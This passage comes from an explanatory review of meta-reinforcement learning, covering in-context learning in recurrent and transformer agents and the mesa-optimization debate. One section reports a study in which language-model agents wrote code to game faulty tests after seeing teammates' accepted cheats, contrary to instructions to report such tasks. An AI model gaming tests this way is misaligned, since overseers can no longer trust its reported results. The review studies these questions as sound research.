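| Average episodes per lifetime | Three-armed bandit | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
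| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

| Memory, in tokens | Three-armed bandit | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 256 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 128 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 32 | −0.05 | – |

Reward necessarily disappears without repetition or memory. An agent cannot benefit from exploring a machine it will pull only once, and Thompson sampling's reward fell from 0.61 to −0.07 over the same range of lifetimes. The memory results are more informative because the amount of memory required depends on the task. A window of 256 tokens was ample for the bandit but far too short for the gridworld, where a single episode takes up much more of the window.

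In the third condition, training ignored all reward after the current episode. Surprisingly, the bandit agent still did about as well as before. The score in the gridworld fell from 0.67 to 0.41, which was still well above random play.

Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to "pseudo-Thompson sampling". They suggest that the transformer's value estimates vary with irrelevant details of its context, as if it were drawing samples from a distribution over possible rewards. Choosing the highest estimate would then resemble Thompson sampling. In support, they show that the agent's choices vary widely across runs at first and become more consistent as it gathers evidence.

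The bandit result also fits a simpler explanation, that the agent is greedy and maximizes only the next expected reward. If payout probabilities are drawn from a uniform distribution, a failure on the first pull lowers an arm's expected payout below that of an untried arm, so a greedy agent will switch. Untried arms also start with equal expected payouts, so small differences in context could make the first choices look random. In Duan and colleagues' bandits, the greedy rule matched or beat Thompson sampling with 10 or 100 pulls. To show that the agent is sampling, the experimenters would have to check whether it chooses each arm with roughly the probability that the arm is the best.

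Rentschler and Roberts trained their agent on records of random actions, so it kept seeing the results of every action no matter how its own preferences changed, and the fourth step of the trap could not occur. RL² learns from its own choices, so their result does not show that it would keep exploring under the same conditions.

### Tasks outside the training distribution

An agent can also learn well on its training tasks and fail to learn on others. Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained agents to find goals on one quarter of a circle and tested them on the other quarters. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0 and a network trained from scratch on the test task scores 1. With frozen weights, RL² scored −0.49 on this task and 0.00 on a simulated running robot with unfamiliar target speeds. When they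 continued ordinary training on the test task, the scores rose to 0.52 and 0.78, but this takes far more experience than the few episodes that learning in the hidden state uses.

Agents can also fail when given a new kind of objective. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated walker on 10,000 variations of its body, always rewarding it for walking forward. The agent adapted to new bodies, but not to rewards for crouching or walking backward. The objective had never varied in training, so the agent had no need to infer it from rewards.

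The alternative method estimates the objective outside the policy network, using a hand-designed regression on observed rewards. It did adapt to the new objectives, which suggests that a general-purpose rule can help where a learned one has become too specialised.

Inner learning works on a wider range of tasks when training is more varied. In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent-style networks to imitate optimal actions on random MDPs. They kept the number of training sequences at 128,000 and varied the number of different tasks they came from. The middle column shows how far the network's prediction error fell within a lifetime on unseen tasks.

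| Training tasks | Largest fall in error | Steps to reach an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | never |
| 1,000 | 38% | never |
| 10,000 | 84% | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | 85% | 5,100 |

When trained on 100 tasks, the network reached an 80% fall on those tasks within 880 steps. It had apparently learned to recognise which of them it was facing, which is of little use on a new task. Networks trained on more tasks adapt more slowly because they have more possibilities to rule out, so a test that covers only the first few episodes can make the more general learner look worse.

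The spread of the tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained transformers on linear prediction problems, each defined by a point on a sphere, using only points within a certain angle of one pole. Once that angle reached about 120 degrees, the transformers could also solve problems from the opposite side of the sphere. In reinforcement learning, *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a small loss on tasks between the training tasks and a larger one on tasks beyond them.

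Results on new kinds of task conflict. *METTA*, whose memory changes by gradient steps while the agent acts, succeeded in more than half of its attempts at robot-arm tasks from families absent from training, far more often than RL². Grigsby and colleagues' agent failed on five held-out tasks from the same collection. The METTA paper attributes its agent's success to the adaptive memory, but switching off the gradient steps made little difference on the smaller of its two benchmarks with unseen task families, where the agent can see the goal's coordinates. Something else in the design must account for much of the success there.

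### Lifetimes longer than those in training

An agent can get worse at a familiar task when the task runs for more episodes than the agent's training histories did. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents trained on a search task with histories of about 10 and about 50 episodes. At the tenth episode, the agent trained on shorter histories had the higher return, 0.83 against 0.75. By the fiftieth, its return had fallen to 0.53, while the other agent's had reached 0.98.

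One possible reason recurrent agents fail on sequences longer than those in training is that their memory enters states that training never produced. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, found support for this in recurrent language models. Further training on a wider range of starting states, using about 0.1% of the original training compute, let models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens handle sequences of 128,000.

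Such a fix would not help an agent whose strategy suits only a short lifetime. Lange and Sprekeler's grid agents earned less per step when the test lifetime was longer or shorter than their training lifetime. An agent that has learned to walk straight to the small reward will keep doing so however much time it has, and will never look for the larger reward, even if its memory works perfectly.

### Predicting whether inner learning will appear

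Inner learning is useful only if different tasks call for different actions that the current observation does not reveal, and the lifetime is long enough for the agent to gain more from the information than it loses by gathering it. If either condition fails, a fixed policy is optimal, and better training will not make the agent learn within its lifetime.

When both hold, inner learning still depends on three things about the agent and its training:

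- The memory must span the gap between finding information and using it.
- The training data must keep showing exploration followed by good use of the result. If the agent generates its own data, exploration has to become profitable before training suppresses it.
- The tasks must be numerous and varied enough that recognising the training tasks is not sufficient. This matters mainly for learning on new tasks.

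Training needs to credit an agent's actions for rewards in later episodes when the agent must give up immediate reward to gain information, but not when the greedy choice is also informative.

To diagnose an agent that does not adapt, the experimenter can first compare its return with that of a simple hand-written policy that explores and then exploits. If the hand-written policy's return is no higher, the comparison gives no evidence of a failure. If it is higher, the experimenter can retrain the agent on a version of the task in which exploring does not reduce reward. Success on this version would suggest that the exploration trap caused the original failure, while continued failure would suggest a problem with the memory or some other problem with training.

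## From recurrent networks to transformers and language-model agents

A recurrent agent can fail in a long lifetime because its hidden state has lost information from hundreds of steps earlier. Transformers avoid this by storing an entry for every past step. Researchers have used transformers to build much larger agents that still learn new tasks with frozen weights, including agents based on language models.

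### Looking up the past

At each step, a transformer turns its input into three vectors: a key, a value and a query. It stores the key and the value, then compares the query with all the keys stored so far. The result is an average of the stored values, in which entries with better-matching keys count for more:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_j}}\; v_i$$

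Researchers call this operation attention, and a full network stacks many layers of it.

Attention can replace a running summary, as a slot machine example shows. Suppose the value stored for each pull is its reward, and the network attends equally to all pulls of the left arm. After $k$ successes and $f$ failures, the average is $k/(k+f)$. This is 1 after one success and also after ten in a row, so it doesn't reflect the number of pulls. But if the network also attends to two constant entries, one with the value 1 and one with the value 0, the average becomes $(k+1)/(k+f+2)$, which is the Bayesian estimate for a uniform prior. A transformer can therefore recompute the estimate at every step without storing it.

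A transformer doesn't need to compress the history until the history outgrows the context window, the maximum number of steps the network can attend to. Its stored entries contain the whole history by design, so decoding a belief from all of them would not be very informative. However, its memory use and computation grow with the history, while a recurrent network does the same amount of computation at every step.

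DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, compared recurrent and attention-based memory by training three agents of equal total size on a large collection of 3D tasks. The plain GRU failed to adapt. A transformer did best, but a recurrent network that could also attend to 64 of its own past activations recovered most of the difference. The plain GRU lacked a way to look things up, and recurrence itself did little harm. The team trained each design only once, and the comparison doesn't show whether the GRU couldn't store the information or training failed to teach it to. Training was at least part of the problem in Duan and colleagues' bandit experiments, where a GRU could imitate the Gittins index but did not learn to match it from reward.

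### Learning from reward or from imitation

Researchers working with transformers call this kind of adaptation in-context reinforcement learning. The context is whatever the network has observed on the current task, and the agent's performance improves as the context grows while its weights stay fixed. RL² fits this definition but is older than the term. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) traces the term to a 2023 paper on Algorithm Distillation by Laskin and colleagues.

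Algorithm Distillation trains a network by imitation. Researchers run an existing reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and record each run from the first episode until the algorithm converges. The network then learns to predict each action from everything before it in the record. Since the actions improve over each record, the network has to imitate the improvement too. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer instead takes a sample of interactions with a task and learns to predict the best action, which the researchers know during training.

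| Method | What the network learns to output | Behaviour if training succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | actions that raise the return over the lifetime | Bayes-optimal |
| Algorithm Distillation | the next action of a learning algorithm | like that algorithm, including how it explores |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | the best action for the task | like Thompson sampling, if it samples its actions |

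The last row follows from Ortega and colleagues' argument that a network becomes a Thompson sampler if it learns to predict the actions of an expert who knows the task. But the agent has to sample from its predictions. If it always takes the most likely action, it will never try the unknown arm in the two-pull problem.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang find it unsurprising that a network trained to imitate a learning algorithm behaves like one. Reinforcement pretraining, as in RL², is harder to explain because nobody shows the network a learning algorithm. They also argue that memorising the training tasks cannot explain the adaptation, citing a test in which the best arms were the opposite of those in training. That argument depends on the test tasks being different enough from the training tasks, since a network can also adapt by recognising a task it has seen before.

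In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found both kinds of adaptation in one small network. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state of a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each training sequence came from one of $K$ fixed chains. When $K$ was small, the network used the whole sequence to identify the chain, then retrieved that chain's transition probabilities from its trained weights. When $K$ was large, it looked up earlier occurrences of the current state and predicted what had tended to follow them, a method that also works on new chains.

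Both strategies match a Bayesian predictor, but with different priors. The first strategy's prior covers only the $K$ chains used in training, while the second's covers the wider distribution of chains. At intermediate values of $K$, the network learned the general method first and then, with further training, replaced it with memorised chains. If the same happens in agents, training for too long on a fixed set of tasks could remove their ability to learn new ones. Gibson and colleagues' networks took no actions, so their experiment doesn't show whether this happens in agents.

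### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

The Adaptive Agent, or AdA, applies the RL² procedure on a far larger scale. Its tasks take place in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world that the agent sees in first person. Each task has its own terrain, objects, goal and rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they touch. When the designers hide some or all of the rules, the agent has to experiment, and a wrong combination can destroy something it needs.

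XLand 2.0 allows more than $10^{40}$ different tasks, and the main single-agent version of AdA trained on a pool of 25 billion. An episode lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps. In training, a lifetime had between one and six episodes. (The DeepMind paper uses "trial" for an episode and "episode" for a lifetime.)

Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much. The team therefore kept an archive of tasks on which the agent's estimated regret was high in the last episode, and trained the agent only on those. This worked much better than choosing tasks uniformly, especially when the agent had many episodes to adapt. Selecting tasks this way also changes the distribution of training tasks, which is the agent's prior according to the theory, so the agent should expect tasks more like those in the archive than like a random draw from XLand.

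On more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, AdA scored higher in its final episode when it had more episodes. It kept improving in lifetimes of up to 13 episodes, twice as long as any in training. In its first episode, it did as well as an agent trained only on single-episode lifetimes, so learning to adapt had not made its first attempts worse.

The team also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-written tasks. AdA improved at least as quickly as they did, particularly in the first few episodes, although the human players complained of lag. In one task, the player must avoid combining the wrong pair of objects. AdA tried different combinations at first, and after finding the solution, it carried it out more efficiently in later episodes. AdA failed on a task that people could solve, which requires using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare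 in XLand, so this failure fits the general rule that inner learning works best on what training has covered.

Between 6 million and 265 million transformer parameters, larger networks adapted better, and the benefit of size was greater when the agent had more episodes. Increasing the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion also helped, especially for the larger network. But Hoppmann and Scholz point out that the large network did worse than one with 23 million parameters when both were trained from scratch. The large network did better only when it spent the start of its training partly imitating a smaller, already trained agent.

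A longer memory also improved AdA's scores. Its transformer stores activations from a limited number of recent steps, and these carry some information about earlier steps. This indirect reach of 1,800 steps already covered lifetimes of at most 1,500 steps, but extending it to 4,200 still raised scores in those lifetimes. Information was apparently easier for the agent to use when it could look it up directly than when it had to recover it from the activations of later steps.

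Nobody can compute the optimal policy for XLand, so we cannot tell from AdA's reward and behaviour whether it is close to Bayes-optimal. Hoppmann and Scholz describe AdA as a transformer version of variBAD, with an explicit distribution over tasks. DeepMind calls it model-based RL², and the architecture in its paper has no such distribution. It is therefore still unknown whether AdA's activations contain something like a belief.

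Later work has mostly tried to extend such agents' memory and make them easier to train. AMAGO, by Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, trains a transformer on stored experience from earlier versions of the agent. Only its observation encoder has to change between environments. Other designs add attention between whole episodes to reduce the compute needed for training. A 2024 system called ReLIC extended in-context learning to 64,000 steps in embodied tasks.

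### Running a learning rule in the forward pass

The Bayesian argument describes how an optimal agent behaves, but not what its network computes. Recent theoretical work addresses the computation, but only for policy evaluation, where the policy is fixed and the network estimates the value of a state, meaning the discounted reward that will follow that state.

The standard method is temporal-difference (TD) learning. It describes each state $S_i$ by a vector of features $\phi_i$ and estimates the state's value as $w^\top \phi_i$. After each transition, it adjusts $w$ to reduce the prediction error, which is the difference between this estimate and the sum of the reward and the discounted estimate for the next state.

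Wang, Chandra and Zhang study a linear transformer, in which attention uses the raw match between query and key without the exponential or the normalisation. Earlier work had found particular weights for this network with which each layer performs one TD update on all the transitions in the context:

$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \sum_i \big(R_{i+1} + \gamma\, w_l^\top \phi_{i+1} - w_l^\top \phi_i\big)\,\phi_i$$

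Here $l$ is the layer number. The vector $w_l$ describes the value estimates implicit in the activations at that layer. It is not one of the trained weights, and it starts from zero whenever the network processes a new context.

Suppose state A always gives a reward of 1 and leads to B, while B gives no reward and leads back to A, with $\gamma = 0.5$. The context holds one transition from each state. After one layer, the estimates for A and B are 1 and 0. After two they are 1 and 0.5, and after four they are 1.25 and 0.625. Each added layer runs one more step of the algorithm, so the estimates approach the true values, 4/3 and 2/3, as the network gets deeper.

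To explain why training would produce these weights, Wang, Chandra and Zhang consider the average change that training makes to the weights $\theta$ and take its size as the loss:

$$J(\theta) = \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,\delta\, \nabla_\theta \hat v_\theta(s)\,] \,\big\rVert_1$$

where $\hat v_\theta(s)$ is the network's output and $\delta$ its prediction error. They prove that with the TD weights, this loss goes to zero as the number of layers goes to infinity. Since it cannot be negative, the TD weights are a global minimiser in that limit. The proof requires all layers to share the same weights and fixes many of those weights at zero.

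"Global minimiser" here means only that the loss is zero, so training does not, on average, move away from these weights. Other weights may have the same property, and the proof doesn't show that training reaches any of them. In experiments, however, networks with 30 layers did arrive at the TD pattern, with some noise, after training on 20,000 random tasks. They did so even when training used complete observed returns as targets instead of TD updates. The inner algorithm was therefore not a copy of the outer one, which agrees with what Rabinowitz found in recurrent networks.

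Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, extend the theory to the softmax attention that real transformers use. Their update changes the estimate for a state $s$ by a weighted average of the prediction errors $\delta_k$ in the context:

$$v_{l+1}(s) = v_l(s) + \sum_k K(S_{k-1}, s)\,\delta_k$$

where $K(S_{k-1}, s)$ is the attention that $s$ pays to the $k$-th transition. The convergence proof requires each state to pay more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of its attention to earlier visits to itself. With $\gamma = 0.9$ that is over 95%, which leaves little room for learning about one state from another. Even then, guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in the initial error takes at least 45 layers, although the actual error may fall faster.

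Depth matters less if the network can generate intermediate results and read them back in. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) prove in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* that a single linear layer can perform one TD update this way for each vector it generates. The error falls geometrically with the number of generated steps, down to a floor that depends on the length of the context. The proof works with sampled transitions, while the training prompts of Wang, Chandra and Zhang list every state with its exact transition probabilities.

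When the prompt contains the exact rewards and transition probabilities, there is no uncertainty about the task, so a Bayesian would compute the same values as TD learning. On short contexts the two would differ, because a Bayesian would also use its prior over tasks. The proofs concern the limit of long contexts or full knowledge, so they don't establish which method a network uses when evidence is scarce. They also involve no choice of actions and therefore no exploration. Xie, Chen and colleagues leave the extension to control for future work.

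### Training language models across attempts

Language models are transformers trained on huge amounts of text, and they can adapt to information in their context before any training to explore. The chain-of-thought paper cites work by Song and colleagues in which language models improved over repeated attempts when the prompt included numerical rewards for earlier ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning does little to encourage improvement across attempts because it usually rewards each attempt separately.

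Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a four-billion-parameter language model to maximize reward across several attempts at a task. Their method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three episodes, each starting from the same state. After a failed episode, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next one. An action's return includes rewards from later episodes, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per episode, so a reward in the third episode contributes 36% of its value to the returns of actions in the first.

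The researchers compared LaMer with several ordinary methods that used the same number of training episodes. The table shows the percentage of tasks that LaMer and GiGPO, the strongest of the ordinary methods, solved within one, two and three attempts. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Webshop is a simulated online shop.

| Task | GiGPO: 1, 2, 3 attempts | LaMer: 1, 2, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|
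| Sokoban | 41.6, 43.6, 44.1 | 42.4, 52.0, 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0, 54.9, 55.1 | 44.1, 66.4, 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4, 74.6, 75.2 | 67.8, 84.4, 89.1 |

On Minesweeper, GiGPO's agent later solved only about 6% of the tasks it had failed at first, while LaMer's solved 54%. LaMer's agent did worse on the first attempt at both Minesweeper and Webshop, as expected if it gave up some immediate success to gather information.

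Part of the gain could come from variety, since an agent that never repeats a failed attempt has more chances to succeed. LaMer's attempts were more varied than those of agents trained in the ordinary way. But variety isn't enough by itself, because the untrained model's attempts were the most varied and it solved only 8.6% of Minesweeper boards within three tries. In Sokoban, the whole puzzle is visible from the start, so a failed attempt uncovers no hidden facts and a perfect planner would gain nothing from it. The improvement there must come from better planning or from avoiding plans that have already failed.

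The agent's success also depended on what it carried from one attempt to the next. It solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles with only its written reflections, compared with 34.8% with only the full record of its earlier moves. On all three tasks, it did better with reflections alone than with both. A transformer doesn't need to compress its history, but this agent did better with a short summary. The reflections play much the same role as a hidden state, except that people can read them.

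The benefit extended to new kinds of task. In a text-based household simulator, agents trained on four types of chore then attempted two others. LaMer's agent succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object and 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary training. LaMer took about twice as long to train because the episodes of a lifetime have to run one after another.

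### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

A history that nobody designed as training can also greatly change a language model's behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Their instructions were to report any task they could not complete and not to write code aimed at particular tests. Some agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

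Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna with fixed weights. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The next table shows how the rate rose with the number of accepted cheats in the file. Luna's starting rate is higher in the table, probably because the agents also read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, adding only that sentence raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68.

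| Accepted cheats in the file | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Replacing the context removed most of the change, much as resetting the hidden state makes a bandit agent start over. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty file in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

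In a broad sense, these agents learned something from their history and applied it to a new problem. It is less clear that they ran a learning algorithm as an RL² agent does. An RL² agent tries actions, observes the rewards and changes its choices accordingly, whereas most of Vaid's agents read about someone else's result and then submitted once.

Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may just show the agent a method that works. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which supports the first explanation. An agent that treats acceptance as evidence about what the team allows is doing something like updating a belief. But most agents also copied a cheat that the file labelled "rejected". When an AI reviewer assigned the labels and rejected nearly all the cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat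 also cheated. This result is harder to interpret because about a third of agents cheated even with an empty file in some of the other experiments. Some of the copying looks like imitation, since a learner guided by outcomes would have little reason to adopt a method it had only seen rejected.

The history did not affect every model in this way. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. As in RL², the trained weights determine what a model does with its history, but Vaid's experiments do not show which part of training made the models differ. Calling the behaviour an inner reinforcement learning algorithm would require evidence that an agent responds to its own results, for example by giving up the cheat over a series of problems once cheating is no longer rewarded.

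## Whether learning in the hidden state is learned optimization

Outer learning can produce an agent that keeps learning by a rule nobody wrote. AI safety researchers have asked whether such an agent is also an optimizer, because an optimizer that arises in training may pursue an objective its designers did not choose. Their terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019).

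"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a set of options, such as actions, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The training algorithm is the *base optimizer*, and it selects models by the *base objective*. In RL², these are the outer learning algorithm and the expected return over a lifetime. If training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, the model is a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it uses to choose among its options is its *mesa-objective*. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to work in training.

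The two objectives can differ without anyone noticing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to seek doors or red things, and it would earn the same reward either way until it met a blue door. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and *outer alignment* is that of making the base objective match what the programmers want.

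The definition depends on how a system works internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger said he doesn't define optimizers by their behaviour because a model that searches and a model that applies a bundle of heuristics can act identically throughout training and then behave differently in new situations.

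### Three programs that make the same choices

The two-pull problem, with one unknown arm and one known to pay with probability 0.55, shows how hard the definition is to apply. At least three programs follow the best policy:

| Program | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Stored rule | Pulls the unknown arm, then repeats it if it paid and switches if it didn't |
| Score and compare | Scores the unknown arm 0.556 at first, then 0.667 after a success or 0.333 after a failure, and pulls it if the score exceeds 0.55 |
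| Look-ahead | Works out the expected total of each possible plan, finds 1.108 for exploring and 1.10 for not exploring, and takes the higher |

These programs behave identically on this problem, so a record of play can't show which one an agent is running. The look-ahead program is an optimizer by the definition. The stored rule is not, because training compared the alternatives and left only the result in the weights. The program that scores and compares is harder to classify. It rates two options and takes the better one, but so does almost any program that ranks its outputs, and a definition loose enough to include them all would make most trained agents mesa-optimizers.

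The updating of counts is just as ambiguous. Suppose an agent has pulled an arm $n$ times and its Bayesian estimate of the payout is $V$. After the next reward $r$, the new estimate is

$$V + \frac{r - V}{n+3}$$

A program that counts successes and failures can estimate an arm's success rate $V$ by division. Updating that estimate after each reward $r$ is also one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac12 (r-V)^2$, with a learning rate that shrinks as evidence accumulates. Hubinger and colleagues class learning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms improve parameters with respect to an objective. On that reading, a network that keeps a running estimate might also be an optimizer. Its objective would be an accurate estimate, and another part of the network would still have to choose the arm.

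Findings from trained bandit agents can be explained by counting plus a decision rule. The hidden state tracks something close to a belief, and the results can be explained without assuming that the network compares future courses of action before it pulls an arm.

Hubinger and colleagues do give reasons to expect search on other tasks. In a toy model, training has a total budget $P$ of optimization, measured in bits, to spend on $N$ kinds of situation that each need a different policy. It can tune the policy for each situation directly, or it can spend $f(x)$ on a model that does $x$ bits of optimization itself whenever it runs. The best choice is

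$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Direct tuning must be divided among all $N$ situations, while work done at run time goes entirely to the current one. If $f(x) = x^2$ and $P = 100$, the best $x$ is 1 for two situations, 5 for ten, and 10 (which uses the whole budget) for twenty or more, so variety favours search. But bandits don't meet the model's assumption that tuning must be divided, because one set of counts and one rule work for every machine.

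They argue that memory also favours search, because a network that can store intermediate results can compute for longer. They describe a network that keeps its state across episodes as hypothetical, although RL² agents had kept theirs across the episodes within a lifetime since 2016. Elsewhere in the paper, they name RL² and the 2016 experiments of Wang and colleagues as the existing research that seems closest to producing mesa-optimizers.

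### The dispute of 2020

The question became a public argument in 2020, when Adam Scholl published notes on an interview with Matt Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind. Botvinick had discussed the 2018 work on the prefrontal cortex. Scholl's argument went roughly like this:

1. The network's performance keeps improving after its weights stop changing.
2. The improvement must therefore come from a second learning algorithm, which runs in the network's activations.
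3. Nobody set out to build this algorithm. It appears whenever a system has memory, reinforcement learning trains its weights, and its tasks are related.
4. This is a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization, and so tentative evidence that training is strongly drawn towards it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted the first two steps but argued that basic theory already predicts them. In a bandit, the best policy has to depend on past rewards, because the agent can't see which arm is better. Reinforcement learning usually finds good policies, so Shah thought a network that explores and then settles on an arm was unsurprising and shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how common mesa-optimization is. He compared it to an agent playing the video game Pong, which looks at the ball before deciding where to move. He thought the result was almost no evidence about whether the weights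 encode a search.

The weakest premise here is that reinforcement learning finds the good policy. Shah himself said that it needs many caveats, and training often fails in practice. On the Harlow task, for example, most networks never reached top performance. A success is therefore some evidence about what training can reach. But it doesn't establish Scholl's conclusion, because training reached a policy that depends on history, and all three programs in the table have such a policy.

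Step 3 is also overstated. The network needed its reward as an input as well, and Duan's group set out to produce a learning algorithm of this kind.

Scholl replied with two cases that sounded to him like search. The first was the two-step task, where Wang and colleagues had described their network as model-based. That description rests on a pattern of choices that a crude rule also produces without any planning. The second was the maze agent of Duan and colleagues. Scholl found it hard to imagine how the agent could reliably locate the target without doing something reasonably described as searching. The agent does search the maze, but by moving through it. A program that follows the wall also searches a maze in this sense, without evaluating any plans.

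Shah agreed that "conditioning on observations" and "giving rise to a separate learning algorithm" are both reasonable descriptions of the network. He objected only to treating the second as a new finding. He also argued that if "search" is defined broadly enough to cover every system that learns quickly, then any generally intelligent policy trained by deep reinforcement learning is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment could make that more or less likely.

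Hubinger agreed with Shah about the evidence, saying the result was neither new nor informative about the internal structure of models. Scholl wondered how this fit with the 2019 paper, which had singled out the same line of research as the closest to mesa-optimization. The two statements are compatible, because a training setup can be a promising place to look for learned search even though nobody has yet looked inside the network and found it.

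In another exchange, about how simple the inner algorithm might be, Nevan Wichers suggested that a related agent could be following a rule such as "usually pick the image that brought the most reward recently". Another commenter answered that such networks learn the sufficient statistics of the Bayes-optimal solution, which a play-the-winner rule does not need. The later comparisons of hidden states with exact beliefs mostly support this reply, but they don't show that the network searches. Training can do the work of inference in advance and store the result as a fast update, so an algorithm can be much better than a simple heuristic without containing any search.

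### Search, control and learning

Abram Demski distinguished *mesa-searchers* from *mesa-controllers*. A mesa-searcher looks through options and picks one, while a mesa-controller steers towards a goal by responding to what it observes, as a thermostat does, without comparing alternatives. Defining mesa-optimizers by search makes the concept easier to reason about. But Demski pointed out that a controller could also pursue the wrong goal, so researchers might solve the problem in theory and still face it in practice.

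Demski thought that learned learning algorithms make controllers less reassuring, because a controller that can learn may adapt to situations its designers did not foresee. Controllers otherwise seem less dangerous than searchers, since they do not plan with a model of the world.

He then asked when adaptation deserves to be called learning. A system that predicts the weather illustrates the question. If rain always lasts exactly two days, the system only has to learn that fact. If long rainy spells are more likely to continue, its forecasts of rain improve with each wet day, which begins to look like learning. If the patterns themselves keep changing, a good forecaster has to adapt so broadly that it resembles a general learning algorithm. A new agent doesn't suddenly appear inside the system at any point in this series.

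Demski reserved the term *mesa-learner* for a system that has acquired a general-purpose learning algorithm, as opposed to a very good model of the situations it was trained on. He said he had no idea which of these the reinforcement learning systems had acquired. Others in the discussion called the two "task learning" and "task location". "Task location" describes bandits better, because the agent has learned in training what kinds of machine exist and only has to find out which one it has. Training on many random MDPs instead of a few seems to move networks towards task learning.

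Demski at first called the emergence of learning algorithms significant evidence for mesa-optimization in existing systems, but after the discussion he revised this to a small amount of evidence. He still expected inner alignment problems to be more common than he had previously thought, because he now saw a gradual progression from good prediction to general learning and no reason for it to stop partway.

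Conjecture's *why almost every rl agent does learned optimization* separates two claims that the 2020 argument treated as one: that learning in activations is already more common than most people think, and that learned planning will probably emerge as such systems grow. The experiments on recurrent agents support the first claim far better than the second.

### Does the agent pursue the reward it sees?

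If a bandit agent is not clearly an optimizer, it may not have a mesa-objective, but one can still ask what its behaviour aims at. After training, reward reaches the agent only as an input. The agent might act to make that input high, or it might pursue a proxy that usually accompanied reward in training, like the red objects. Or it might use each reward only as evidence about which arm to pull, as it would use a label on the better arm. These possibilities lead to the same choices in ordinary play.

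Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019) proposes training an agent that sees its previous reward, then changing the reward it sees at test time. If the weights contain the goal, the agent should either keep pursuing the original reward or do badly on both rewards. If the agent takes its goal from the input, it should switch to the new reward. Control agents would see either no reward or the reward for each action before they take it.

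Nobody seems to have published exactly this experiment, but two similar ones had opposite results. In the 2018 simulation of the rat experiment, the frozen network's preferences followed a falsified signal about its outcomes. The simulated walker of Grigsby and colleagues did not adapt to rewards for crouching. The difference plausibly comes from training, since only the first network had to use its outcomes to determine what to do.

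An agent can follow a false reward without wanting the reward. Suppose an experimenter swaps the two arms' rewards in a bandit agent's input. An agent that tries to keep the input high will settle on the worse arm, but so will an agent that treats the input as evidence of which arm is better, because it has no other evidence.

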